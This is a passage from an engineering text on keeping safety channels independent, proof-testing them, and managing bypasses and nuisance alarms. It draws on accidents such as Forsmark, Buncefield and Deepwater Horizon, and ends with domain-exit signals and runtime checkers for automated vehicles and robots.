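The 0.0003 covers almost all the other ways to miss a demand. With a battery for each channel, each channel's probability of missing a demand rises from 0.01 to about 0.011, and the two-out-of-three formula gives 0.00036 for the whole system. The third battery cuts missed demands by nearly three-quarters. If a third battery is impractical, the logic can change its voting rule when it detects a dead supply. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency suggests letting the one remaining channel decide, or, in a four-channel system that has lost two, requiring both remaining channels to agree.

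De-energise-to-trip is dangerous when the action itself can cause harm. Inserting the control rods is safe at almost any time, but opening a reactor's relief valve lets coolant escape, and opening it needlessly would start the kind of accident the emergency systems are meant to handle. The agency recommends that such a valve stay in its current position when control power fails, and that an alarm alert the operator. The alarm needs its own power supply, or the same failure will silence it. On the Spanair aircraft, too, the relay's unpowered position was safe for the probe heater but not for the takeoff warning.

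The designer therefore has to choose the state each function takes when it loses power, and check that choice for both normal operation and emergencies. In 1992, staff at the US nuclear plant Millstone 2 found that losing one of its two safety power trains would satisfy the two-out-of-four logic for its emergency systems, even if nothing was wrong with the reactor.

Low voltage can be worse than no voltage, because a relay on a weak supply may hold, release or chatter, and the designer cannot predict which. A voltage monitor solves this by treating any supply outside its permitted voltage range as dead.

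### Northwest flight 255

On 16 August 1987, a Northwest Airlines DC-9-82, the same type as the Spanair aircraft, took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted. It hit a light pole beyond the runway, then a building and a road. Of the 155 people on board, only a four-year-old child survived, and two people on the ground also died. The pilots had not carried out the taxi checklist, which included the flaps, and the takeoff warning did not sound. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1988), a letter to the FAA, explains how investigators traced the warning's failure to a power supply.

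As on the Spanair aircraft, the unit that produced the spoken warnings had three internal power supplies, and the takeoff warning depended on one of them. The FAA's *Northwest Airlines Flight 255, N312RC* lists what the two relevant supplies powered.

| Internal supply | Source of power | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Supply 2 | Left 28-volt bus, through circuit breaker P-40 | Takeoff, captain's stall alarm, landing gear, autopilot disconnect, cabin altitude, speed brakes |
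| Supply 3 | Right 28-volt bus | First officer's stall alarm, altitude alert |

The stall alarm was the only one with a second supply. When both halves of the alarm work, the word "stall" has a slight echo because the two voices are not quite in step. The cockpit recording contained the word without the echo, and the word's frequencies matched the first officer's alarm. The filaments in the first officer's warning light had stretched, which happens when a bulb is hit while hot, but the captain's had not. Supply 2 had therefore been dead, which also explained the silent takeoff warning.

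The investigators then worked backwards along the circuit. The warning unit was almost undamaged, worked when they tested it in another aircraft, and had not latched the relay that records an internal fault. The left bus had been live, since losing it would have put out many cockpit indications and affected the flight data recorder. The wiring between the breaker and the unit was intact. That left breaker P-40, which the crash had damaged too badly to show its earlier condition. The NTSB considered three explanations:

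- Someone opened the breaker on purpose, perhaps to stop a nuisance warning. The recording contained no such warning in the half hour before the crash. There was also no evidence that anyone had touched the breaker between the aircraft's landing at Saginaw, its stop before Detroit, and its departure from the gate at Detroit.
- A brief overload tripped it and the crew did not notice. The breaker was behind the captain's seat, it was getting dark, and the first officer spent no more than two seconds checking the panels. It could also have tripped after that check.
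- It looked closed but did not conduct. Dirt or a thin film on the contacts can block the current, and P-40 had some of the heaviest tarnish that investigators found. Tests on other breakers from Northwest's fleet confirmed that this could happen.

The NTSB could not choose between the explanations. A passenger in the cockpit had heard the takeoff warning work at Saginaw, so the breaker was conducting then. Breakers usually develop the hidden fault after someone opens and recloses them, and the manufacturer knew of no case in which a closed, working breaker had stopped conducting. This makes the third explanation less likely, though several pilots testified that they had got equipment working again by resetting its breaker. The breaker could have tripped unnoticed without anyone touching it, but there is no evidence that an overload occurred.

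### What the failure light reported

The warning unit had a failure light, but losing input power did not turn it on. The manufacturer had added the light to help airlines keep to schedule. If a crew saw it in flight, mechanics could meet the aircraft with a replacement unit. The light therefore came on only for faults inside the unit, which a replacement would fix.

According to the failure analysis the FAA approved during certification, however, the light would also come on if the unit lost input power. Pulling P-40 on one aircraft and checking the light would have exposed the discrepancy.

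Three of the NTSB's recommendations to the FAA dealt with power and monitoring:

- Investigate how reliable circuit breakers are, and how faults inside them can disable working systems.
- Modify the aircraft so that the light also reports a loss of input power, as the original analysis had promised.
- Write guidelines for central warning systems, covering how critical each warning is and how far the system should monitor itself.

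The last recommendation addressed the wider problem that manufacturers and the FAA had often settled such questions by negotiation, with results that varied even between models from the same manufacturer. None of the recommendations included a second power supply for the takeoff warning, so a crew would still have had to notice the light before takeoff.

### Forsmark 1

Forsmark 1, a reactor on Sweden's east coast, had four safety divisions, A to D. Each had its own battery, UPS and diesel generator, and any two divisions could normally cool the reactor after a shutdown. On 25 July 2006, one fault outside the plant disabled half of this system. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency reconstructs what happened:

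1. A maintenance error in the 400,000-volt switchyard caused a short circuit. The voltage fell, and the controllers of the plant's generators raised their output to compensate.
2. When breakers cut the plant off from the grid, the voltage overshot to about 120% of normal, and the surge reached all four divisions.
3. In divisions A and B, the inverters tripped. The batteries still had charge, but it could no longer reach the instruments.
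4. All four diesel generators started. A generator could connect only after a sensor confirmed its speed, and that sensor ran on power from the UPS. The diesels in A and B ran without supplying anything.

The diesel generators should have covered the loss of other supplies, but each depended on the UPS in its own division. A second regional power line could also have fed the safety buses, but a protective relay installed the year before had its phases connected in the wrong order, which delayed the switch to that line.

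The loss of two divisions also affected the voting, because sensors in A and B read zero and so satisfied the two-out-of-four logic for several emergency actions. The reactor shut down, as it should have, but relief valves also opened and released more steam than necessary. The water fell to 1.9 metres above the core, according to KSU (2007), the Swedish nuclear industry's training company. The two remaining divisions kept the core covered, and the level rose quickly once the others had power again.

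Screens and recorders in the control room went dead, and the operators had no confirmation that half of the control rods were fully in. They checked the neutron detectors instead and saw that the chain reaction had stopped. After 22 minutes they reconnected A and B to outside power by hand, and after 45 minutes they confirmed that the reactor was stable.

The fuel was undamaged and no radioactivity escaped. *Safety and Radiation Protection at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2006* (2007), by Sweden's two regulators, SKI and SSI, rates the event at level 2 on the seven-level international scale and notes that this common-cause failure was not foreseen in the plant's safety analysis. According to an assessment by the plant's owner and SKI, which KSU reproduces, operators could still have restored power from the normal system in good time if all four divisions had failed. If the regional line had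 also been dead, they would have needed to find another source within 40 to 60 minutes, and some fuel damage could have followed.

### Why two divisions survived

All four UPSs had the same design and experienced the same disturbance. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency concluded that units C and D survived "by pure chance", because of small random variations in their protective settings. KSU thought slight differences between the circuits had probably weakened the surge in C and D.

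The manufacturer, AEG, gave a similar explanation, based on differences in the size and shape of the voltage. Hans-Peter Nee, a professor of power electronics, questioned this in KTH's *Statement of opinion of the final report by AEG Power supply systems* (2006). He pointed out that the voltage had first dropped by half for 300 milliseconds. All four units should have detected this drop and switched to their batteries, so AEG still had to explain why only two had detected it. Duchac and Noël wrote in *Disturbances in the European Nuclear Power Plant Safety Related Electrical Systems* (2011) that nobody knew why the other two diesels had not been affected.

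None of these accounts attributes the survival of C and D to a protective feature that A and B lacked. A slightly larger surge might have disabled all four, so their survival is no evidence that the divisions were independent.

Duchac and Noël report that another plant of very similar design had already stopped powering its diesel speed controls from the UPS, but that Forsmark's staff probably did not know this. Reisch (2006), in *At Forsmark Multiple Safety Layers were Effective in protecting the reactor*, considered the public alarm exaggerated, but observed that the plant had tested its new electronic units only one at a time.

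### What changed at Forsmark

Before the reactor could restart, SKI required UPSs that could withstand 130% of normal voltage, and diesel generators that could start and connect without the UPSs. It also required control room displays that would not mislead operators during a loss of power. Operators also had to be able to control the plant's gas turbine from the control room, according to SKI's announcement, relayed by the electricity exchange Nord Pool (2006). SKI allowed the restart in late September. Oskarshamn 1, a reactor with a similar UPS arrangement, stayed shut until January 2007 while its owner rebuilt the system.

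The 130% limit soon looked too low. In May 2008 a surge at Olkiluoto 1 in Finland reached 150%. Later simulations for Forsmark showed that rare combinations of faults in the equipment controlling its generators could produce about 160%. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, the plant disabled some of that equipment's functions, which lowered the calculated maximum to 142%, and by 2010 it had adopted 142% as the new design limit for short surges.

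Ten years after the event, Forsmark engineers Smed, Lamell and colleagues (2016) reported in *Grid Interference on Plant Operation* that the speed sensors now ran on direct current and the plant had corrected the obvious faults, but the generic problem remained. Their options for reducing it included isolating the UPSs with a small motor-generator set and running diesels disconnected from the grid during thunderstorms and electrical maintenance.

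### Fukushima Daiichi

Better converters and trip settings don't protect power supplies from flooding. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, including diesel generators, switchboards and batteries on the lower floors. Units 1 and 2 lost all power, including direct current, and their shared control room lost its readings of water level and pressure. Workers recovered some of the readings by wiring vehicle batteries to the instruments. Unit 3's batteries survived, so its operators could still read their instruments at first, even though the diesel generators had failed.

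### Checking a claim of independence

An assessor can test a claim that two supplies are independent by asking the questions below.

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Where do the two supplies last meet? | A trace of each one back to its battery, generator or grid connection |
| Does a backup need power from the supply it replaces? | A test in which the backup starts and connects with that supply dead |
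| What are the highest and lowest voltages that could reach both, and for how long? | A study of the site's own faults, including one in which a protective device acts late |
| Does the equipment keep working at those voltages? | Tests of its operation as well as its insulation |
| Which device disconnects first? | Trip settings measured on the installed units |
| Do both use the same model of converter, breaker or relay? | Parts lists and maintenance records |
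| Could one fire, flood or lightning strike reach both? | A walk along the cable routes, with floor heights and flood levels |
| How many votes disappear with each supply? | A table of the channels on each supply and the result of losing it |
| Is the unpowered state safe in an emergency as well as in normal operation? | A separate answer for each valve, pump and alarm |
| Will anyone know that a supply has failed? | A demonstration with its input disconnected, and an alarm on a different supply |

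The tank's two converters do not have separate power supplies, because they share a distribution board. Moving one to another board would help only if the boards have separate sources, but giving each channel its own battery would cover a mains failure whether or not they do. If both converters are the same model, their independence still depends on how that model responds to the highest voltage the site can produce.

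## Testing channels and showing when one has failed

Hidden faults can build up in any rarely used channel, such as the fuel tank's automatic trip, even if it has its own sensor, wiring and battery. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* points out that the chance of an undetected failure keeps growing until someone finds and repairs the fault. Sites therefore carry out proof tests, which are planned tests to find hidden faults before the channel is needed.

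### How the test interval sets the failure probability

Suppose a channel develops hidden faults at a constant rate of r per hour. A technician tests it every T hours, finds any fault and repairs it at once. The probability that the channel is dead t hours after a test is 1 − e^(−rt), which is close to rt when rt is small. It starts at zero after each test and climbs to about rT just before the next one. A demand can come at any moment, so the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average of rt over the interval:

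PFD (one channel) ≈ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ rt dt = rT/2

In a one-out-of-two system, both channels have to be dead. If they are independent and the technician tests them at the same time, the probability of this is (rt)², and the average is:

PFD (one out of two) ≈ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (rt)² dt = (rT)²/3

Lundteigen and Rausand derive the same results in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, and also derive (rT)² for two out of three. For two channels, squaring the single-channel average would give (rT)²/4, which is too low because both channels are least reliable at the same time, just before a test, even though neither affects the other.

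If hidden faults occur at a rate r of 0.00001 per hour, a channel develops one about every 11 years. With yearly tests, rT is 0.00001 × 8,760 = 0.0876, so one channel has a PFD of about 0.044 and the pair about 0.0026. With monthly tests, rT is 0.0073, and the PFD falls to about 0.0037 for one channel and 0.000018 for the pair.

If a share β of the faults disables both channels, the shared part behaves like a single channel:

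PFD (one out of two) ≈ βrT/2 + [(1 − β)rT]²/3

| Arrangement | Yearly tests | Monthly tests | Improvement from monthly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.044 | 0.0037 | 12 times |
| One out of two, independent | 0.0026 | 0.000018 | 144 times |
| One out of two, beta of 5% | 0.0045 | 0.00020 | 23 times |

With a beta of 5%, common causes account for about half of the pair's misses under yearly tests and more than 90% under monthly tests. Testing more often still helps, mainly by shortening the time a shared fault stays hidden. A single channel tested monthly misses slightly fewer demands than this pair tested yearly, so a site considering a second channel should first look at how often it tests the one it has.

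Staggering the tests makes the pair more reliable without requiring more tests. If the technician tests one channel in January and the other in July, the independent part of the PFD falls from (rT)²/3 to 5(rT)²/24. A shared fault also lasts half as long on average, provided that the technician checks the other channel whenever one fails its test. With yearly tests and a beta of 5%, the PFD drops from 0.0045 to about 0.0025. Staggering also makes one person less likely to make the same mistake on both channels.

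All these formulas assume that a test finds every fault, takes no time and leaves the channel working.

### Four ways to find a fault

| Method | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Self-test | The channel checks its own memory, voltages and circuits every few seconds or minutes | A blocked sensor, a wrong alarm setting, a fault in the checking program |
| Comparison | A monitor compares two channels and raises an alarm if they differ | The same error in both, and faults that show only when the reading should change |
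| Heartbeat | The channel sends a regular message, and a receiver raises an alarm if the messages stop | A wrong reading from a channel that is still running |
| End-to-end test | Someone changes what the real sensor measures and checks that the final action follows | A fault that starts after the test, or appears only in conditions the test did not reproduce |

The first three work continuously, which makes a large difference. Suppose self-tests find 90% of the faults in the single channel above. The remaining 10% stay undetected until the yearly test and contribute 0.0044. If each repair takes 24 hours and deliveries continue during repairs, the detected faults add another 0.0002. The total is about the same as for two channels with a yearly test and no self-tests. But this holds only if someone responds to the fault message, and the 90% is usually the designer's estimate.

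A heartbeat is a message sent at regular intervals so that its absence can trigger an alarm. The tank's logic card could send one every second, with a timer in the control room that sounds a horn if three seconds pass without one. This catches a failed card, a cut cable or a lost power supply. The timer needs its own power supply, and each message should contain a counter so that the receiver can reject an old message that a faulty link keeps repeating. The program should send the message only after it has read the sensor and finished its calculation, because a heartbeat sent by a separate task can continue after the measuring task has stopped.

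Comparing channels works best when the quantity they measure changes during ordinary use. Two gauges should rise together during a delivery, so a stuck one soon stands out. Two float switches near the top of the tank both stay dry for years, so they give the same reading even if one or both have failed.

Only an end-to-end test that starts at the sensor covers the whole chain. The US Chemical Safety Board's investigation of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery found that technicians tested a critical high-level alarm every six months, usually by pushing its float up with a metal rod. This did not test whether the float responded to liquid, so it hid a defect that probably kept the float from responding properly. The alarm did not sound on the day of the accident. Its manufacturer recommended testing it by raising the liquid in the float's chamber instead.

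Some parts are hard to test while a plant is running. Fully closing a large shutdown valve stops production, so sites often test it by moving it only part of the way. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* uses made-up failure rates to show how this affects the probability of failure on demand (PFD). A valve has 0.016 dangerous failures a year, and the plant can test it fully only every four years, which gives a PFD of 0.032. A partial test every three months finds the faults behind 0.009 of those failures and lowers the PFD to 0.015. Even hourly partial tests would not bring it below 0.014, because only the full test finds faults such as a valve that doesn't close fully.

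### How often crews checked the takeoff warning

After the 1987 Detroit crash, McDonnell Douglas advised airlines by telex to check the takeoff warning before every flight. The check takes seconds. According to FlightGlobal, the crew moves both throttles forward and listens for the warning, which should sound because the aircraft is not set for takeoff.

The telex was only advice, and airlines' procedures drifted from it. Spanair required the check before the first flight of the day but, as Defense Daily reported, let crews skip it on later flights if at least one pilot had stayed on board. That rule makes sense for settings that a new crew might not know about, but a relay or a breaker can fail even when a pilot has stayed on board.

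Suppose an aircraft makes six flights a day, one every two hours, and the crew can check the warning 20 minutes before each takeoff. If they check it only before the first flight of the day, the average takeoff comes 5 hours and 20 minutes after the last check. If they check it before every flight, each takeoff comes 20 minutes after a check. If the warning fails on average once every 1,000 hours, it will not be working on about 1 takeoff in 190 with daily checks, and about 1 in 3,000 with a check before every flight.

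On 29 October 2008, ten weeks after the Madrid crash, EASA issued directive 2008-0197, which made the check compulsory before engine start on every flight for the DC-9, MD-80, MD-90 and Boeing 717 families. A non-binding FAA safety alert issued a week later quotes EASA's concern that at some airlines "the check is performed less frequently" than the manufacturer had intended. According to CIAIAC, Spanair changed its checklist to match the directive and told crews to repeat the whole pre-start checklist after any maintenance.

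Nobody can say whether a check at the gate would have saved the Spanair flight. The check would have exposed the fault if the warning had already failed when the crew restarted the engines, but not if it failed later, during the taxi to the runway.

Hearing the horn during a test does not show that every sensor works. If the horn sounds because the slats are retracted, the flap sensor may still be broken. In its 1993 circular, the FAA therefore asks manufacturers to show that their tests verify each sensor individually, along with the logic and the horn. On the MD-82, a voice names each item that is out of position, so a pilot learns more by listening to the whole message than by stopping at the first tone.

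These warnings are used in practice. CIAIAC searched NASA's collection of safety reports and found 51 that involved takeoff warnings, 27 of them from attempts to take off in an unsafe configuration. In one case, a Boeing 737 took off with its flaps retracted because a tripped breaker had disabled the takeoff warning. At about 100 feet, the stall warning shook the control column, and the first officer noticed the problem and extended the flaps.

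### Buncefield

On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began flowing into Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London. The tank had a gauge with three alarms and, above them, an independent high-level switch that was meant to sound a final alarm and close the incoming valves. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), a report by Britain's regulators for major accident hazards, describes how the gauge and the switch both failed.

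At 3:05 the next morning, the gauge stuck. All three of its alarms used the stuck reading, so none sounded. By 5:37, petrol was spilling from the roof vents. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded just after 6:01. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, but the industrial estate next door would have been much busier on a weekday.

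The independent switch was less than 18 months old. A rising floating deck was supposed to lift a weight hanging below the switch, which raised a magnet and tripped an electrical contact. A lever on the outside let technicians raise the magnet by hand:

| Lever position | Effect on Tank 912's switch |
|---|---|
| Up | Sets off the alarm, as a test |
| Horizontal | Normal operation |
| Down | Disables the switch |

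The lower position existed only because the same model could also detect low levels, which this tank did not need. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, did not explain this to Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed the switch. Motherwell's staff seem to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and they left it off. After each test, the lever either stayed in the disabled position or could fall into it.

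Repeating the test could not reveal the problem, because each time the technician raised the lever, it moved out of the disabled position and the alarm worked. The lever also moved the magnet without the floating deck, so the test did not check the first part of the chain.

A test that can leave the channel disabled adds its own term to the failure probability. If the chance of this is h, and the channel then stays disabled until the next test:

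PFD ≈ rT/2 + h

With h at 1 in 100, the figure for the channel tested monthly rises from 0.0037 to about 0.014, and testing more often does not reduce the increase. The remedy is to change the equipment or the last step of the procedure. After the accident, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below horizontal. A second person checking the lever after the test would catch the same error, as long as both people know where the lever should be.

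The gauge had already stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors often freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes they called Motherwell, but nobody found the cause. The supervisors did not log every case, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck.

This also changed what the site needed from the switch. At one fault a week, or about 50 a year, the switch would have faced five demands a year if supervisors had missed even one in ten during a delivery. That is far more than an overfill switch should face. HSE's rule of thumb is that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be much less than 1, so that tests find faults in the switch before it is needed.

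The gauge stuck two and a half hours before the tank overflowed, so comparing the tank's level with its filling data could have caught the fault in time. Later versions of the gauge software could raise an alarm when the two did not match. The supervisors could not easily make the comparison themselves because they had no direct reading of the flow in that pipeline, and their single screen showed only one tank fully at a time, with Tank 912 at or near the back of the stack.

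Management had also tolerated failed channels. Staff knew by early April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but kept using the tank, and Motherwell did not fit a new switch until 1 July. A neighbouring tank ran without a working switch for at least nine months. The control screen showed a red emergency stop button that nobody had ever connected, and several supervisors did not know this.

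### The Deepwater Horizon control pods

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded, killing 11 people. The blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on the seabed wellhead, included a blind shear ram with blades to cut the drill pipe and seal the well. If the rig lost power, communications and hydraulic pressure, an emergency system called the deadman was supposed to close the ram automatically.

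Either of two control pods, blue and yellow, could trigger the ram. Each pod had two electronic modules with separate batteries, and each module energised one of two coils on the valve that operated the ram. One working module should have been enough to trigger it. The CSB found hidden faults in both pods when it studied the recovered equipment.

In the blue pod, missing or disconnected wires probably falsely indicated that the rig had lost power and communications. The pod then switched to its own 27-volt battery and waited for the third condition, a loss of hydraulic pressure, until the battery ran down. By the day of the accident, the pod could not have opened the valve.

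In the yellow pod, someone had wired the valve wrongly, so the two coils' magnetic fields cancelled each other when both were on. This should have disabled the pod too. But one of its module batteries was failing and was probably too weak to work on the cold seabed, which would have left only one coil energised and allowed the valve to open. The CSB reproduced this by miswiring a similar valve, which stayed shut until one coil lost power.

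The CSB therefore thinks that the emergency system most likely closed the ram because two faults happened to offset each other. The ram did not seal the well because the drill pipe had buckled and lay partly outside the blades. This account contradicts earlier investigations, which did not have all the test results, and the CSB could not rule out every alternative. The evidence that both pods had hidden faults is stronger than the evidence about what the ram did that night.

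Crews had missed these faults because their tests didn't cover them. They regularly closed the ram, but the required test used a low-pressure circuit and the emergency system used a high-pressure one. Neither US rules nor recommended industry practice required a test of the deadman, and nobody on the rig could monitor its batteries. A 2003 study for the US offshore regulator had warned that the first sign of a fault in such a system would be its failure to work when needed.

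After the accident, the rules required tests of the deadman, and an industry standard said to test it by cutting the power and hydraulics to the whole preventer and checking whether the sequence runs. The CSB objected that this test passes if either pod works, so a crew could pass it and then lower a preventer to the seabed with one failed pod. To confirm the redundancy, the crew has to trigger each of the four modules separately.

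In the manufacturer's factory procedure, the tester first cut each module's power and communications and checked that nothing happened for 30 seconds, then cut the hydraulic pressure and checked that the sequence started within 15 seconds. The tester then repeated the test in the opposite order. This would have exposed the fault in the blue pod's wiring, because a pod that already registers a loss of power starts the sequence too early.

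The yellow pod's valve opened when either coil worked alone but stayed shut when both did, so testing each coil separately would have missed the fault. Both the manufacturer and Transocean, the rig's owner, had procedures for rebuilt valves that included energising both coils together. The CSB found no record that anyone had followed them for this valve. Testers therefore have to test redundant parts separately to find a dead one, and together to check whether they interfere with each other.

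Tests can also give misleading results. In the first round of examinations, a switch on the investigators' equipment that selected one coil or both worked the opposite way from what they believed, so they had to reinterpret the results. The yellow pod's weak battery also went unnoticed until they tested it under a realistic load, because a failing battery can show a normal voltage when it is supplying little or no current.

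### Bypasses and nuisance alarms

A bypass deliberately disables a channel, usually so that someone can test or repair it. It may be a key switch, a closed valve on a sensor line or a clamp that stops a shutdown valve from moving. Operations Engineer advises that the test include a check that every bypass is back to normal.

Time spent in bypass can matter more than hidden faults. If a test takes the channel out of service for m hours and deliveries continue, it adds m/T to the failure probability:

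PFD ≈ rT/2 + m/T

The sum is smallest when T = √(2m/r). For a two-hour test and the failure rate used above, that is about 630 hours, or 26 days. Weekly tests would give a PFD of about 0.013, twice the minimum, because the channel would spend more time in bypass. If the site stops deliveries during tests, the second term disappears and more frequent tests always lower the PFD.

Repairs have the same effect. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a one-out-of-two system with yearly tests, in which each channel develops an average of one hidden fault per million hours and a repair takes a month. Hidden faults contribute 0.000026 to the failure probability. If the site keeps operating with both channels disconnected while it repairs one, the repairs add 0.0015, nearly 60 times as much. The site should either bypass only the faulty channel or stop operating until the repair is finished.

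People also switch channels off because the alarms annoy them. The FAA calls an alarm a "nuisance warning" if it sounds at the wrong time even though the system is working as designed. Some takeoff warnings sounded whenever a throttle was far enough forward. Crews who taxied on one engine to save fuel needed more power from it, so they set off the horn before they were due to extend the flaps. The FAA warned that such alarms tempt crews to deactivate the system and teach them to ignore valid warnings. Crews could easily deactivate it by pulling the circuit breaker, and the NTSB could neither confirm nor rule out that someone had done so at Detroit.

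The crew's reaction is understandable, because if an alarm sounds falsely once a week and a real danger occurs once in ten years, about 520 of every 521 alarms are false. Telling people to take each one seriously will not work for long. The designer has to remove the cause of the false alarms, for example by choosing different engine signals to arm the warning. That change can cause missed warnings, so the FAA asks manufacturers to show that neither false alarms nor missed warnings occur at any realistic combination of weight, slope, temperature and running engines.

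At Buncefield, supervisors routinely relied on alarms to know when a tank was nearly full. When space was short, they sometimes let fuel rise past the high alarm and occasionally past the high-high alarm. Everyone in the control room could change the alarm settings.

Sites cannot avoid bypasses altogether, but they can make them hard to forget. A lamp in the control room can stay lit while a channel is disabled, and a timer can restore the channel or sound an alarm when the planned work should be over. The logic can also block a second bypass while the first is active. At each shift change, the outgoing operator should hand over a list of disabled channels, with the reason for each and the name of the person who will restore it.

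## Detecting when automated vehicles and machines leave safe operating conditions

No single measurement shows when an automated vehicle has left its operational design domain, because the domain has many limits and nobody can list everything a vehicle might meet on a road. Overflow in a fuel tank is simpler to detect, since the height of the fuel shows when the tank is about to overflow. For a vehicle, the designer has to find a signal for each limit and then, as with the tank's two sensors, trace that signal to its source to see whether it comes from the same equipment that drives the vehicle.

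Software often enforces some operating limits and leaves the rest to people. In 2018, Uber was testing automated cars in Tempe, Arizona, on mapped routes, at up to 45 mph and in any weather except heavy rain and snow. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software would not engage away from a mapped route, but the operator in the driver's seat had to judge the weather.

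### Six signals of domain exit

| Condition | Signal the driving system usually has | Same sensors and software as the driving? | A separate source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked sensor | Blurred image, or fewer laser returns | Yes | A dirt detector in the sensor's cover |
| Bad weather | Software's estimate of visibility | Yes | Rain sensor, or a roadside weather station |
| Lost position | Mismatch between the sensors and the map | Usually | Satellite positioning, if the vehicle does not already steer by it |
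| Unmapped roadworks | Cones and signs that the cameras recognise | Yes | Closure notices from the road agency |
| Unfamiliar object | Low confidence in what the object is | Yes | A distance sensor that triggers braking for any solid object |
| Failing power | Voltage and battery charge | Usually not | A voltage monitor with its own supply |

Most of these signals are by-products of driving, so they require almost nothing extra, but a fault in the driving system can remove them. Uber's cars checked their position by matching readings from lidar (which measures distance with laser light), cameras and motion sensors to a detailed map, but all of these sensors also helped to drive the car. The cars used satellite positioning only to find their place when the system engaged.

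A drone often has fewer landmarks to compare with a map. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a review of faults in machines that combine software with physical motion, describes false satellite signals that mislead navigation without changing the software. Sound at the right pitch can also make a drone's gyroscope resonate and register rotation that isn't happening. A second gyroscope of the same model would probably resonate at the same pitch, so the drone needs a different kind of motion measurement to detect the error.

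Detecting an unsafe condition does not help if the vehicle's response is too weak. On faster roads, Waymo's robotaxis could detect a potentially impassable flooded lane and slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a recall notice filed with the US road safety regulator. Waymo's interim remedy, also described in the report, was to tighten the weather limits on its service and update its maps. Both measures help keep the cars away from floods, so safety depends less on how they respond to one.

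Cameras and lidar both rely on light, so neither is a good backup for the other in smoke. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* describes how, in June 2026, an empty robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, drove into a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and had no cones around it. A message from the fire service would not have depended on the view from the car.

Battery charge is easier to measure than visibility, but the designer still has to choose how low it can fall before the car should end a trip. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in July 2026 ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. A charge reserve based on distance is too small if the last mile can take three hours in traffic.

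### A camera that judges its own view

Suppose a car's software uses images from a single camera both to find obstacles and to estimate how far the camera can see. A film of water then smears the lens. The software finds no obstacles and estimates a clear view of 80 metres, although it can recognise objects only up to 40 metres away.

The car should be able to stop within the distance it can see. If v is its speed, t its reaction time and a its braking deceleration, the visible distance d has to be at least:

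d = vt + v²/(2a)

With a reaction time of 1 second and braking of 5 m/s², a car that can see 80 metres ahead can stop within that distance from about 85 km/h. If it can see only 40 metres, the maximum safe speed falls to about 56 km/h. A car that wrongly estimates its view at 80 metres, drives at 85 km/h and first recognises a stopped vehicle at 40 metres will hit it at about 72 km/h.

A rain sensor gives separate evidence. It shines infrared light into the windscreen and measures how much reflects back inside, which falls when there are drops on the glass. It can't detect fog further ahead, or mud on a camera mounted elsewhere. Lidar can measure visibility more directly. If the map shows a wall 80 metres ahead and the laser returns end at 40 metres, something is blocking the light. But many robotaxis also use lidar to drive, so their lidar measurement of visibility is only partly separate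 from the driving system.

The value of the second measurement depends on when each one fails. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 episodes of poor visibility, the camera misses obstacles in 100. The camera's visibility estimate fails to give a warning in 50 episodes and the lidar check fails in 100, so the lidar check is worse on average. But a smeared lens causes both missed obstacles and missed warnings. If 40 of the camera's 50 failures to warn fall among the 100 episodes where it misses obstacles, and the lidar's failures are spread evenly, the lidar check fails in only about 10 of those dangerous episodes.

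| Visibility check | Failures in all 1,000 episodes | Failures in the 100 dangerous episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, if its failures were spread evenly | 50 | 5 |
| Camera, with failures caused by the same smeared lens | 50 | 40 |
| Lidar | 100 | 10 |
| Either one can slow the car | 5 | 4 |

The less accurate check prevents more accidents because it usually works when the camera does not. A test that reports only the average failure rate would favour the camera. The designer needs to know how often each check fails when the driving system also performs badly.

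### A simple checker over a complex controller

Modern driving software relies on neural networks. Bulusu points out that these networks lack the stability guarantees of older controllers and are highly sensitive to inputs that differ from their training data. Engineers cannot test every situation, but they can put a much simpler program between the network and the motors. This design, called Simplex or run-time assurance, has a complex controller that normally runs the machine, a simple controller that can only do something safe such as stopping, and a checker that chooses between them.

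In a warehouse robot it could work like this:

1. The complex controller proposes a speed and direction.
2. The checker reads the distance to the nearest obstacle and calculates where the robot will be at the next check if it follows the proposal.
3. The checker works out whether the simple controller could still stop the robot in time from there.
4. If it could, the proposal goes to the motors. If not, the simple controller takes over and brakes.
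5. The complex controller regains control only after the robot has a comfortable margin again, so that the two don't keep switching back and forth.

Suppose the robot moves at 2 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s², the checker runs every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. The robot needs 2 × 0.3 + 2²/(2 × 1) = 2.6 metres to stop. The checker therefore has to intervene before the nearest obstacle is closer than 2.6 metres, regardless of what the obstacle is or how the network has classified it. Engineers can analyse this rule completely, which they cannot do for the network.

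The rule can fail if its inputs or its assumptions about the machine are wrong. If both controllers use the same distance sensor and it reads 5 metres when the true distance is 2, the checker will allow a collision. On a wet floor that halves the braking, the robot needs 4.6 metres to stop, so a checker still set to 2.6 will act too late. A heavier load can have a similar effect. Bulusu gives the example of a drone whose payload changes how it responds to its motors, so that control settings that kept it stable no longer do. The checker therefore needs its own domain-exit signals, such as a measurement of the robot's actual braking.

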